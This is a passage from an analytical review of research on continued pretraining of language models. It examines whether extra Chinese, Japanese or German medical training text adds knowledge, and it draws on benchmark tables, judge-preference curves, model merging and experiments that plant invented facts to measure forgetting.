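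The results across the 13 languages show that this score depends on much more than stored knowledge. Each test used the same base model and translations of the same questions and instructions. After 65,000 instructions, accuracy was 1.659 in Indonesian and 0.539 in Telugu. LLaMA's stored facts were the same in both tests, so the threefold difference must come mostly from how well the model could read, write and retrieve facts in each language, though poorer translations or training answers may also have hurt Telugu. Indonesian, Swahili and Vietnamese had the three highest averages, and all three use the Latin alphabet, which appeared constantly in LLaMA's training data.

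Zhao and colleagues also rely on evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people. In the original study, GPT-4's ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.949 with the human ranking when both used star ratings. Those models included GPT-4 itself and some far weaker systems. Agreement about models so far apart does little to show whether the difference between 2.379 and 2.464 is real. GPT-4 also favoured longer answers much more than people did.

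### All the models learned from the same answers

Every model was trained on the same 950,000 BELLE instructions. *Chinese-Vicuna* (2025), which describes another Chinese model, notes that ChatGPT generated all of the BELLE data. Each model therefore saw hundreds of thousands of examples of ChatGPT's tone, structure and typical content. The models could have ended up alike because they imitated ChatGPT about equally well, even if their knowledge differed.

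Ji, Gong and colleagues, who developed BELLE, report in *Towards Better Instruction Following Language Models for Chinese* (2023) that adding 500,000 BELLE examples to a smaller instruction set raised a LLaMA model's score from 0.670 to 0.762 on a scale from 0 to 1. They warned that part of the gain may have come from the similarity between BELLE and their own test questions. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by using a test written by others, though both that test and BELLE consist of everyday Chinese requests.

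The instructions also contain a good deal of Chinese text, and a rough estimate shows how much. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the size of one BELLE set as about 917,000 instructions, and the file listing for BelleGroup's *train_1M_CN* shows that it takes up 458 megabytes. That is about 500 bytes per example. Allowing 50 bytes for field labels, and three bytes for a Chinese character, leaves about 150 characters:

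$$950{,}000 \times 150 \approx 140 \text{ million characters}$$

In an example from Cui and colleagues, LLaMA's original tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, turned a 28-character sentence into 35 tokens. At that rate, the instructions come to about 180 million tokens. Rarer characters take three or four tokens each, so the total could well be closer to 300 million, and training on the data more than once would multiply it. Masking the instructions would reduce the number of tokens the models trained on directly.

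That is a substantial amount of Chinese compared with the 500 million tokens in the researchers' largest pretraining run, and just 50 million tokens had been enough to lower Chinese perplexity from 10.2 to 6.6. In the 950,000-instruction setting, the model listed with no further pretraining had therefore still trained on a large amount of Chinese through its instruction data, and unsurprisingly it caught up in fluency.

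But this explanation is limited, because even 300 million tokens is only 0.3% of the 100 billion in Open Chinese LLaMA's further pretraining. If that pretraining had added a great many facts, the instructions could have passed on only a small part of them to the other models. The extra pretraining either added few facts or added facts that the 453 tasks rarely required.

### Could the exams have detected new knowledge?

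Similar exam scores are good evidence of similar knowledge only if the exam can register a difference. Cui and colleagues published C-Eval results for LLaMA and Chinese LLaMA, including an early version of the latter trained on 20 gigabytes of text instead of 120. They tested the untuned models with five solved examples in the prompt, and their instruction-tuned versions with none:

| Model size | Extra Chinese text | Untuned | After instruction tuning |
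|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | none | 27.8% | – |
| 7B | 20 GB | 27.2% | 30.7% |
| 7B | 120 GB | 28.4% | 36.4% |
| 13B | none | 29.6% | – |
| 13B | 20 GB | 33.7% | 36.7% |
| 13B | 120 GB | 33.3% | 41.5% |

The untuned 7-billion-parameter models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Corrected for guessing, LLaMA scored 3.7% and Chinese LLaMA 4.5%. With both scores this low, the test can't show that Chinese LLaMA learned nothing new. Even LLaMA-13B, which Zhao and colleagues cite as a model with more knowledge, scored less than five percentage points above guessing.

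Some other rows suggest that extra Chinese pretraining does help. At 13 billion parameters, training on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text raised the score by about four points. The test has more than 12,000 questions, so sampling of the questions alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Increasing the text from 20 to 120 gigabytes made no difference in the untuned models but coincided with a gain of about five points after tuning. Cui and colleagues think instruction tuning may have let the models use what they had learned from the additional text.

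Their comparison can't establish this, because the models trained on more Chinese text also received more instructions (4 million or more, against 2 or 3 million), with an emphasis on science. A model could also score higher on exams because it reads Chinese better, without having learned any new facts. Still, given the table, it is hard to conclude from similar scores that untuned 7-billion-parameter models have similar knowledge. Researchers who adapted models to Japanese have since reported results that differ from those of Zhao and colleagues.

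OpenLMLab's own tests support the same conclusion. Without any instruction tuning, Open Chinese LLaMA raised accuracy from 25.9% to 71.5% on CHID, a fill-in test of Chinese idioms, and from 31.5% to 45.5% on OCNLI, which tests whether one Chinese sentence follows from another. Reading comprehension and the classification of news headlines also improved a great deal. Most of this is skill with the language, but the meaning of each idiom has to be learned individually, much like a fact. Training on the 100 billion tokens evidently taught the model thousands of small things about Chinese, though not necessarily about virology or law.

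### The models differ in more than the amount of text

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more Chinese training text, because the models also differ in vocabulary, training method and the mix of text. Chinese LLaMA used low-rank adapters, with about 6% of its parameters trainable, while all of Open Chinese LLaMA's parameters were trainable. The same number of tokens can also represent different amounts of text, because the enlarged vocabulary encodes that 28-character sentence in 16 tokens instead of 35.

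Zhao and colleagues did control for vocabulary in one case. They trained LLaMA on the same 500 million tokens with and without an enlarged vocabulary. After tuning on 950,000 instructions, the average score was 2.279 with the enlarged vocabulary and 2.399 without it, probably because the model starts with no knowledge of what the new tokens mean and 500 million tokens is little training to learn it. This difference of 0.120 is larger than the 0.085 difference between no further pretraining and further pretraining on 100 billion tokens, so a choice about vocabulary could hide the whole effect of further pretraining.

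Ji and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction. After the same instruction tuning, their model with an enlarged vocabulary scored 0.670 and the original LLaMA scored 0.652. But the enlarged-vocabulary model had also received extra training on 3.4 billion Chinese words, which updated only the parameters that represent individual tokens. The two studies don't settle whether a larger vocabulary helps or hurts, but both suggest that its effect is about as large as the differences at issue here.

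These complications matter a great deal for the ranking after 950,000 instructions, because Chinese LLaMA's position there depends on several factors. They matter less for the shrinking gap between LLaMA and Open Chinese LLaMA, which was far too large after 1,000 instructions to be a side effect of the method.

### How small a difference could the experiment detect?

Zhao and colleagues call the differences after 950,000 instructions insignificant, but they give no confidence intervals and report one score for each combination of model and instruction set. A rough calculation helps here. Suppose that accuracy scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 1.2, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 3. The standard error of the difference between two models is then

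$$1.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{453}} \approx 0.08$$

The difference in accuracy between Open Chinese LLaMA and LLaMA was 0.107, so the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to +0.26. The interval would be narrower if both models tended to fail on the same tasks, and wider if it included how much scores vary between repeated training runs.

These numbers are consistent with no difference, but also with a modest real gain. The four averages rise with the amount of pretraining, from 2.379 to 2.399, 2.406 and 2.464, an order that would occur by chance one time in 24. This is weak evidence that further pretraining gave a small benefit that survived the instruction tuning. It is fair to say that the experiment found no large difference, but it can't show that there was none at all.

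### Two results that fit poorly with a simple limit

With more instruction tuning and no further pretraining, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 0.482 to 1.783. That gain was larger than the one from 100 billion tokens of further pretraining in the 1,000-instruction setting. This seems hard to reconcile with the idea that the tuned models had all reached the limit of their knowledge, since one would expect pretraining to set that limit.

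Pretraining could still set a limit on what the model knows if LLaMA had the knowledge all along and 1,000 Chinese instructions were too few to bring it out. This is quite plausible for a model that could barely write Chinese. But it would make accuracy after light tuning a poor measure of knowledge, and there would be no obvious reason to assume that 950,000 instructions brought out everything. The BELLE answers may instead have taught the model some facts directly, in which case pretraining did not set the limit. Zhao and colleagues' data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody sorted the test questions by whether BELLE contained their answers.

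LLaMA2 did better than Open Chinese LLaMA on three of the four exams, so if knowledge were the limit, it should have given better answers. But with the same 950,000 instructions, its average score was 2.448, slightly below Open Chinese LLaMA's 2.464, and its accuracy was also slightly lower.

The mismatch is clearer with Chinese LLaMA2, which was trained on the same Chinese text as Chinese LLaMA but started from LLaMA2. It scored 34.2% on C-Eval in Cui and colleagues' five-shot test, nearly six points above Chinese LLaMA. But in Zhao and colleagues' ratings, it scored lower than both Chinese LLaMA (2.360 against 2.406) and LLaMA2, which had no extra Chinese pretraining.

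None of these differences in ratings is large enough to prove that the model with more knowledge gave worse answers. LLaMA2 did score 0.069 higher than the original LLaMA, as we would expect if knowledge limited the ratings. But overall, the ratings don't follow the exam scores. The exams may be a poor measure of the knowledge that everyday requests require, or something other than knowledge may have limited the ratings. LLaMA2 may also have been weaker in Chinese than Open Chinese LLaMA, which was trained on far more Chinese text, and that weakness could have cancelled out an advantage in knowledge.

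### What a knowledge limit would predict

If the models' knowledge limits their scores, the scores should level off as instruction data grows and stay level even when the answers come from a better teacher. If the models instead converged because they all imitated ChatGPT, training on better answers would raise the scores again.

The level should also depend on the model. Suppose researchers tuned LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA2-7B identically until each stopped improving. If knowledge is the limit, the models whose base versions could already produce more of the relevant facts should settle at higher accuracy on factual questions. A shared teacher or a crowded rating scale would tend to bring them all to the same level. This test would need models that are equally good at Chinese, or questions in English, so that language skill does not determine the order.

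If a model answers wrongly because it lacks a fact, it should also still answer wrongly when the question is reworded or asked in English, or when the prompt includes a few solved examples. If such changes recover much of the missing accuracy, the tuned model contained knowledge that its original answers did not show.

The most direct experiment would vary only the knowledge in the pretraining text. Researchers could take two copies of a model whose score had levelled off and continue pretraining each on a different set of Chinese text. The sets would be equal in length and similar in style, but only one would contain the facts needed to answer the test questions. Both copies would then receive identical instruction tuning. If a lack of knowledge had limited the score, only the copy trained on those facts should become more accurate. If both improved equally, they had needed more practice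 with Chinese.

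## Adapted models followed over training and compared with their originals

The Chinese comparison tested only finished models, so it could not show how their results changed during training. Researchers can track such changes by saving copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains and giving every copy the same tests. If response quality levels off before knowledge does, similar ratings are weak evidence that the models have stopped learning.

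Doll and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models on German medical text and compared them with the originals over the course of training. Four were Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and four were Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion). Each made one pass through 7.3 million web documents, 9.5 billion tokens in all. The researchers saved 18 checkpoints per model, closely spaced at the start and further apart later.

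Every checkpoint answered multiple-choice questions from the anatomy, clinical knowledge and college medicine sections of a professional German translation of MMLU, and from a machine-translated version of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Each checkpoint also answered 216 medical requests in German. GPT-5-mini compared each answer with the original model's and rated one better or declared a tie.

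### Merging the trained model with the original

Further training on raw text tends to weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers blended each checkpoint with its original before testing it. They used spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. Let $w_0$ be a set of weights from the original, $w_1$ the same weights after training, and $\Omega$ the angle between the two as vectors. The merged weights are

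$$w = \frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\, w_0 + \frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\, w_1$$

At $t = 0$ this gives the original model, and at $t = 1$ the further-trained one. Intermediate values of $t$ give points on an arc between the two, which avoids the shrinkage that a plain average causes when two vectors point in different directions. The researchers varied $t$ from layer to layer. The attention weights, which let the model relate tokens to one another, came mostly from the original in early layers and mostly from the further-trained model in late ones. The feed-forward weights followed the opposite pattern.

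Every main result in the study therefore describes a merged model, and merging can raise a score for reasons unrelated to the new text. Medical web pages presumably did not teach the smallest Qwen3 model arithmetic, yet its score on German arithmetic problems fell from 9.4% to 5.1% after the medical training and then rose to 18.2% after merging.

### Measuring when each curve levels off

To turn the judge's verdicts into a score, the researchers used the Davidson model, a way of estimating strength from pairwise contests that allows for ties. If $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the strengths of two models, and $\nu$ reflects how common ties are, then

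$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \nu\sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j}}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \nu\sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j}}$$

A tie is most likely when the two strengths are close. On the resulting scale, 0.5 means the checkpoint and its original are equally good. The Qwen2.5 models levelled off between 0.61 and 0.70, and the Qwen3 models between 0.53 and 0.64.

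The researchers then fitted each model's scores with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and gradually flattens:

$$y(x) = y_0 + (A - y_0)\left(1 - e^{-x/\tau}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the number of training tokens in billions, $y_0$ the starting score, $A$ the level the curve approaches, and $\tau$ the pace. The curve reaches 90% of its total gain at $c_{90} = \tau \ln 10$. Some scores barely moved compared with their noise, and a fitted pace means nothing for these, so the researchers kept only fits that explained at least 60% of the variation:

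| Measure | Median tokens to reach 90% of the gain | Models with a usable fit |
|---|---|---|
| Judged preference | 1.7 billion | 8 of 8 |
| Shift in token distribution | 1.9 billion | 5 of 8 |
| Exam accuracy | 3.5 billion | 6 of 8 |

The middle measure doesn't use a judge. The researchers counted how often each token appeared in a checkpoint's answers and compared these frequencies with the original's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no tokens in common). This measures only word choice, not answer quality. It settled at about the same time as preference, so the early levelling-off is unlikely to be just a quirk of GPT-5-mini's judgments.

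### What a judge would miss

The fitted curve gives the share of the total gain that a model has made after $x$ billion tokens. Substituting $\tau = c_{90} / \ln 10$ gives

$$\text{share of gain} = 1 - e^{-x/\tau} = 1 - 10^{-x/c_{90}}$$

For a model with 90% points at the two medians, one billion tokens of training gives

$$1 - 10^{-1/1.7} \approx 0.74 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 10^{-1/3.5} \approx 0.48$$

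It has made about 74% of its gain in preference and 48% of its gain in exam accuracy. The same calculation at other points gives:

| Training tokens | Share of preference gain | Share of exam gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49% | 28% |
| 1 billion | 74% | 48% |
| 2 billion | 93% | 73% |
| 4 billion | over 99% | 93% |

The two shares are furthest apart at about one billion tokens, but the row for two billion is more relevant to the question of convergence. Suppose a team used only a judge to compare the two-billion-token checkpoint with the finished model. If the full preference gain is 0.15, the remaining gain is about 0.01, far too little to detect with 216 requests. The team would conclude that the models had converged, even though 27% of the exam gain was still to come. Similar ratings in the Chinese experiment could have hidden a difference in knowledge in the same way.

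### What the early gains consisted of

The researchers also had GPT-5-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5 on separate qualities. In the Qwen2.5 models, helpfulness, clarity and engagement rose quickly and then levelled off. Factuality kept rising until the end of training, most visibly in the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-5-mini's factuality ratings are limited by its own medical knowledge, but the factuality curves closely resembled the exam curves at each model size, and the exam scores don't depend on GPT-5-mini.

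Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Only Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B ended training with higher scores than their originals, and these two also had the clearest exam gains. The German version had just 180 conversations, 151 of them machine-translated, so small score changes on it mean little.

The smallest Qwen2.5 model shows how much exam results and judge preferences can differ. After training, it scored slightly below its original on the exams, but its preference score was about 0.63, calculated from the efficiency figures that Doll and colleagues report. Most verdicts at this size were ties, but when the judge did choose, it tended to choose the adapted model, even though that model had gained no measurable knowledge.

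### How firm the difference in pace is

The comparison of pace covers six models, because two of the exam curves were too erratic to fit. Preference levelled off before exam scores in five of the six. If either order were equally likely, this would happen in at least five of six models about 11% of the time. A Wilcoxon test, which also accounts for the sizes of the differences, gave p = 0.06. The median difference was 1.5 billion tokens (95% interval −0.3 to 3.9 billion). Individually, only Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B showed a clear difference.

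Leaving out the other two models probably makes the evidence look weaker than it is. Their preference scores rose along a clear curve while their exam scores showed no clear trend, which fits the idea that a model's style can improve without its knowledge improving.

GPT-5-mini rated the answers, with no human raters. The researchers chose it partly because it agreed well with GPT-5.4 on 100 pairs, but both models come from the same company and may favour the same kinds of answers. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, fell during the run. It was still at roughly 90% of its peak after 2.5 billion tokens, so smaller steps can't explain why preference had levelled off by then. Smaller steps may explain part of the later flattening in exam scores. If so, the plateau would not mark a limit on what the models could learn.

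### Swallow and the facts of one country

Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, followed a run ten times as long. They continued training the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese, to produce the Swallow models, which they tested roughly every 20 billion tokens. The average score on eight Japanese tests rose the most over the first 20 billion tokens but was still rising at the end for all three sizes.

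That average mixes facts with skills, so the separate tests are more informative. Each cell gives the score before and after training:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions in Japanese (NIILC) | 34.1 → 59.7 | 41.7 → 64.0 | 52.6 → 69.6 |
| Finding answers in a Japanese passage | 79.2 → 85.7 | 85.3 → 90.1 | 90.8 → 91.8 |
| Japanese summaries | 19.1 → 18.3 | 21.4 → 21.7 | 23.6 → 22.7 |
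| Arithmetic in Japanese | 7.6 → 12.4 | 13.2 → 20.4 | 35.6 → 48.4 |
| English to Japanese translation | 17.8 → 25.1 | 21.5 → 27.2 | 26.4 → 30.4 |
| Japanese to English translation | 17.4 → 15.1 | 19.8 → 17.7 | 24.0 → 23.0 |
| Factual questions in English (TriviaQA) | 62.7 → 48.4 | 72.6 → 58.5 | 82.4 → 77.6 |

NIILC is a set of closed-book questions that draws on Japanese Wikipedia and includes questions about Japan's history, geography and public figures. Scores rose by far the most points on NIILC. Many answers changed from wrong to right, and few changed from right to wrong.

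Better Japanese probably accounts for some of the gain. NIILC awards partial credit for matching characters, so a model that writes a name more accurately gains points even if it has learned no new fact. But the original models could already find most answers in a Japanese passage, and the prompts contained four solved examples, so a gain of 17 to 26 points is hard to explain without new facts. The training text also included Japanese Wikipedia, so it must have stated many of the answers.

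Swallow also did worse on English factual questions. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by 14 points, although a tenth of the training text was English. These scores don't show whether the model lost the facts or could no longer retrieve them.

### Comparing 35 models

Swallow is one family of models with one training recipe. In *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns that hold across recipes. The 15 earlier reports they reviewed, on models for languages other than English, used only 2.5 benchmarks on average and often contradicted one another. They then ran 19 English and Japanese benchmarks on 35 models without instruction tuning. Some had been trained mainly on English, some on many languages, and some on Japanese, either from the start or as an addition to English.

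Models' scores in English correlated strongly with their scores in Japanese on academic subjects (0.91), arithmetic (0.94) and programming (0.98). This pattern did not hold for factual questions about Japan. Scores on NIILC, a test of such questions, correlated negatively with scores on most of the English tests.

To summarise all this, the researchers used principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The leading combination, covering 65% of the variation, was close to a general average. The next covered 15% and consisted mainly of two sets of factual questions about Japan and translation into Japanese. The researchers compared both with each model's training budget in a language, meaning its number of parameters times its number of training tokens in that language:

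| Combination of scores | Correlation with English budget | Correlation with Japanese budget |
|---|---|---|
| General average | 0.916 | weak |
| Facts about Japan and translation into Japanese | 0.164 | 0.779 |

The figure of 0.164 is weaker evidence than it looks, because principal component analysis makes its combinations uncorrelated with each other. If the general average has a correlation of 0.916 with the English budget, the other combination's correlation with that budget can be at most about $\sqrt{1 - 0.916^2} \approx 0.40$, whatever the models know. The weak and negative correlations between the raw scores are better evidence that facts about Japan don't come from English text.

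Translation into Japanese also has a large weight in the second combination, so that combination reflects skill in writing Japanese as well as facts. Because the study compares existing models, the effect of the Japanese budget may partly reflect other things, such as how carefully a developer chose Japanese text. The pattern still held when the researchers removed all the models made by adding Japanese to an English base and repeated the analysis on the other 20.

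Saito and colleagues conclude that developers who want better results on academic exams have little reason to add Japanese text. The Chinese null result also came largely from such exams, so a test about Chinese places, people and customs might have shown a clear gain from the same 100 billion tokens.

A recent comparison suggests the same about skills. *JOR-Bench* (Jinnai, 2026) tested models on 1,319 planning problems, such as how many part-time and full-time workers to schedule on a fixed budget. Newer Swallow models, which start from Qwen3, mostly did worse than Qwen3 itself. With Japanese prompts, they averaged 23.5 points lower at 8 billion parameters and 7.4 points lower at 32 billion. But many failures were in formatting. The models had to answer with a marked block of program code, and on one problem set the smaller Swallow model omitted it 47.5% of the time, compared with 23% for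 Qwen3. When Jinnai switched to a different programming library on that set, Swallow scored higher than Qwen3 at both sizes. The Swallow models had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show that the Japanese text caused the losses.

### Medical models that rarely beat their originals

Most evidence on continued pretraining comes from comparing a model before and after the training. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) reports that some developers of medical models never tested their model against its original, and many used a single prompt that might suit one model better than the other.

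The researchers compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. For each model and each test, they tried 11 prompt formats with 10 sets of solved examples and kept whichever of the 110 combinations worked best on a separate set of questions. They bootstrapped the test questions and counted a win or a loss only if the 95% interval for the difference between the two models excluded zero. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

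Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, extended this comparison to ten models and showed how much the result depends on the method. Without solved examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their originals in 9.0% of comparisons on tests of medical knowledge. When the researchers instead chose the prompt to suit only the medical model, and counted any difference in score as a win, the figure rose to 74.2%. Even prompt formats that look equivalent to a person could produce such changes. In one case, the medical model did best with asterisks around the word "Question", and its original did best with hash signs before it.

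They also tested the models in ways that depended less on format:

| Test | Medical model wins | Ties | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, free output | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, output limited to the option letters | 16.9% | 68.5% | 14.6% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning both models on practice questions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Questions on clinical notes, after fine-tuning both | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

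Limiting the output to a letter removed more than half of the medical models' losses. In those cases the medical model may have had as much knowledge as its original but not answered in a form the scoring program accepted. After both models were trained on the same questions, the medical models never lost to their originals and won more than half the time, though by only 1.6 points on average.

Two models built on the same original, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, show this best. Meditron's developers trained it on PubMed articles and clinical guidelines. The training data for Clinical-Camel contained 20,000 PubMed articles, but also general conversations with a chatbot and some exam questions. On tests of medical knowledge, they compared with Llama 2 as follows:

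| Test condition | Meditron wins / loses | Clinical-Camel wins / loses |
|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | 0% / 38.5% | 27.3% / 9.1% |
| Three solved examples | 0% / 30.8% | 0% / 36.4% |
| After fine-tuning both models | 75% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Clinical-Camel's advantage disappeared once Llama 2 was given a few solved examples, so Clinical-Camel had probably learned mainly how to answer questions. Meditron did worse than Llama 2 until both were trained on practice questions, and then did better. One would expect this if the articles had added some knowledge but training on raw text had also made the model worse at exams. The last row covers only four sets of questions for Meditron and two for Clinical-Camel, so it is suggestive at most. The practice questions, up to 211,000 in one set, may also have taught facts, and Meditron may have done better only because it learned these faster.

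### A German study that found gains

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, had reported better results before the checkpoint study. They made two passes through the same German medical documents, about 19 to 25 billion tokens depending on the model's tokenizer, and again merged each model with its original. The exam scores are averages over the same four subjects:

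| Original model | Exam score before | Exam score after | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.5% | adapted model |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 65.3% | adapted model (0.66 to 0.33) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 74.9% | original |

Preference and exam scores moved in opposite directions in the largest model. The judge preferred the adapted Mistral 7B to its original, even though the adapted model switched between languages in 207 of 216 answers and the original did so in only 12.

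The most useful part of the study is a control experiment. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen2.5 7B on an equal amount of randomly chosen German web text, of which less than 1% of the documents were medical:

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Average | Anatomy | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.1% | 54.1% | 50.2% |
| Random German text, merged | 62.9% | 55.6% | 54.4% |
| Medical German text, merged | 65.3% | 65.2% | 54.2% |

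Training on random text produced 3.9 of the 6.2 points gained after merging, and 2.6 of the 5.8 points gained before it. Roughly half of the apparent gain in medical knowledge came from text that contained hardly any medicine, presumably because the model got better at reading German. On MedQA, the medical documents had no advantage over the random text.

That leaves about 2.3 points for the medical content after merging, with a standard error of roughly the same size, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 7 points. The difference in anatomy is much larger, but that exam has only 135 questions, and the difference is also within the margin of error. The checkpoint study used the same corpus and exams, so its exam curves probably reflect better German as well as new medical facts, and the gain in facts alone may have had a different curve.

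### Why the studies disagree

One reason is the way of counting. Nine of the 13 knowledge tests that Jeong and colleagues used have between 100 and 310 questions. Suppose that two models differ on a quarter of the 135 anatomy questions, with one right and the other wrong. The 95% margin for the difference in their scores is then about

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{135}} \approx 0.08$$

A medical model could gain six or seven points and still count as tied with its original. In the German results, Qwen2.5 7B gained 6.2 points on average, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 10.8. Yet its gain on each of the four exams falls within that exam's margin of error if one treats the two models' errors as independent, so a count of wins and ties might have shown this clear improvement as four ties. Testing both models on the same questions narrows the margins, and a count that accounts for this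 might find a win or two.

The way wins and losses were counted can't explain why medical models lost much more often than they won. The tests with restricted output show that format explains part of it. Doll and colleagues gave every model one solved example and did not choose prompts separately for each model, so their gains may be partly due to a lucky choice of prompt.

The originals' existing knowledge probably matters more. Open collections of pretraining text often include PubMed, as Jeong and colleagues point out, so several of the medical models may have trained on articles that were already in their originals' training data. After fine-tuning, medical models that started from Llama 2 won 9 of 14 comparisons on medical knowledge, and those that started from the newer Llama 3 won 3 of 8. These counts are small, but the checkpoint study similarly found smaller changes in Qwen3 than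 in Qwen2.5. By contrast, the German medical pages were in a language that models trained mostly on English handled less well, and the Japanese pages used to train Llama 2 contained facts that English text seldom mentions.

The tests differ in how much they depend on the content of the new training text. Swallow's developers trained it on Japanese Wikipedia and then tested it with questions drawn from the same source. PubMed articles mostly report research findings, and a student could pass many medical exams without knowing those findings. Questions about clinical notes require even less stored knowledge, because the note in the prompt usually contains the answer. It therefore makes sense that nine in ten of those comparisons ended in a tie after fine-tuning.

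Corpus quality is harder to assess. The random-text control is the only direct test here, and it compares medical text with general text rather than good medical text with bad. The developers of the two OpenBioLLM medical models never disclosed their training text.

Token count has no simple relationship to success. The German models made most of their exam gains within 4 billion tokens, while Swallow was still improving at 100 billion. A narrow corpus may soon run out of new facts that are relevant to an exam, after which more passes add little. Swallow's much larger corpus covered a whole country's web pages, so it could keep supplying new facts and restating old ones in different words. Controlled experiments have found that such restatement helps a model recall facts.

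Larger models gained fewer points, which may suggest that adaptation works less well for them. But they also had fewer points left to gain. Dividing each gain by the distance between the original score and 100 removes most of the pattern:

| Test | Model | Gain | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese factual questions | Swallow 7B | 25.6 | 39% |
| Japanese factual questions | Swallow 13B | 22.3 | 38% |
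| Japanese factual questions | Swallow 70B | 17.0 | 36% |
| German medical exams | Mistral 7B | 6.7 | 13% |
| German medical exams | Qwen2.5 7B | 6.2 | 15% |
| German medical exams | Mistral Small 24B | 3.0 | 11% |

The shares differ far more between the two projects than between model sizes within either one. The checkpoint study also shows no consistent effect of size, since a model with 0.6 billion parameters had one of the clearest exam gains, while the score of one with 8 billion barely changed. Size may still affect how well merging works. The judge preferred the original 24-billion-parameter model to a version with slightly more knowledge, and Doll and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had not adjusted their merging settings for a larger model.

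## Controlled experiments with facts placed in pretraining text

If researchers invent a fact and add it to the new text, they can be sure that a model that knows the fact learned it from that text. They also know how often the fact appeared and in what wording. Each occurrence of a fact, in any wording, is called an exposure.

These experiments most often use made-up biographies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) calls the facts in them "atomic", meaning that nobody can derive one from the others. An invented woman's birthday can't be used to work out her employer, for example, so a model that names the employer correctly has either stored the fact or, occasionally, guessed it.

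### A small gain at each exposure, then forgetting

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining an early version of OLMo, whose developers had released its checkpoints and its training data in the original order. They started from a checkpoint and added passages that GPT-4 had written about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Of the 120 passages, 40 appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in the same words, and 40 appeared ten times in different words. The repeats came 100 training steps apart. In each step, the model processed a batch of about four million tokens and updated its parameters once.

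Each passage had 15 test sentences. Five came straight from the passage, five reworded it, and five required combining facts from different parts of it. The researchers recorded the log probability that the model gave to the final words of each sentence.

After each exposure, the log probability of the right ending jumped and then fell, but it usually kept part of the gain. The jump was largest for copied sentences and smallest for those that combined facts. Such gains can build up for a long time before a model's answers change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the right name a probability of 1 in 10,000 and that each exposure adds a lasting 0.2 to the log probability. To reach a probability of one half, the log probability must rise by $\ln 5{,}000 \approx 8.5$, which takes about 43 exposures, and a closed-book test would show no progress for most of that time. Chang and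 colleagues measured only probabilities, so their results don't show when the model would start to write the right answer.

Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. If $R(t)$ is the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak, then

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

With $a = 0.25$, the model loses a quarter of its original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. These are the values of $a$ for the 7-billion-parameter model, starting from the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens:

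| Test sentence | Passage repeated in the same words | Passage paraphrased each time |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combining several facts | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Repeating the same words produced larger jumps, but the gains also faded faster, and the two methods ended at similar levels.

If the fitted lines continued, the model would lose the whole gain after roughly 90 to 760 billion further tokens. This is a long extrapolation, since the main runs ended about 6 billion tokens after the last planted passage. With batches one-sixteenth as large, the model would lose the gain after only 2 to 3 billion tokens, partly because smaller batches mean 16 times as many updates for the same amount of text. The model also tended to forget more with each tenfold increase in steps when batches were smaller.

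If a fact reappears only after the model has lost the gain from the previous appearance, the gains don't accumulate. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval that still allows accumulation the learnability threshold, and think it explains why models know so little about obscure subjects. In continued pretraining with small batches on the 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text, a fact that appears two or three times could also fade almost completely between appearances.

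Checkpoints at 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion training tokens gained about the same amount from each exposure to a new fact. A developer who continues training a mature model should therefore expect to need about as many exposures per fact as at earlier stages. The model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion.

### Facts a model can recite but not recall

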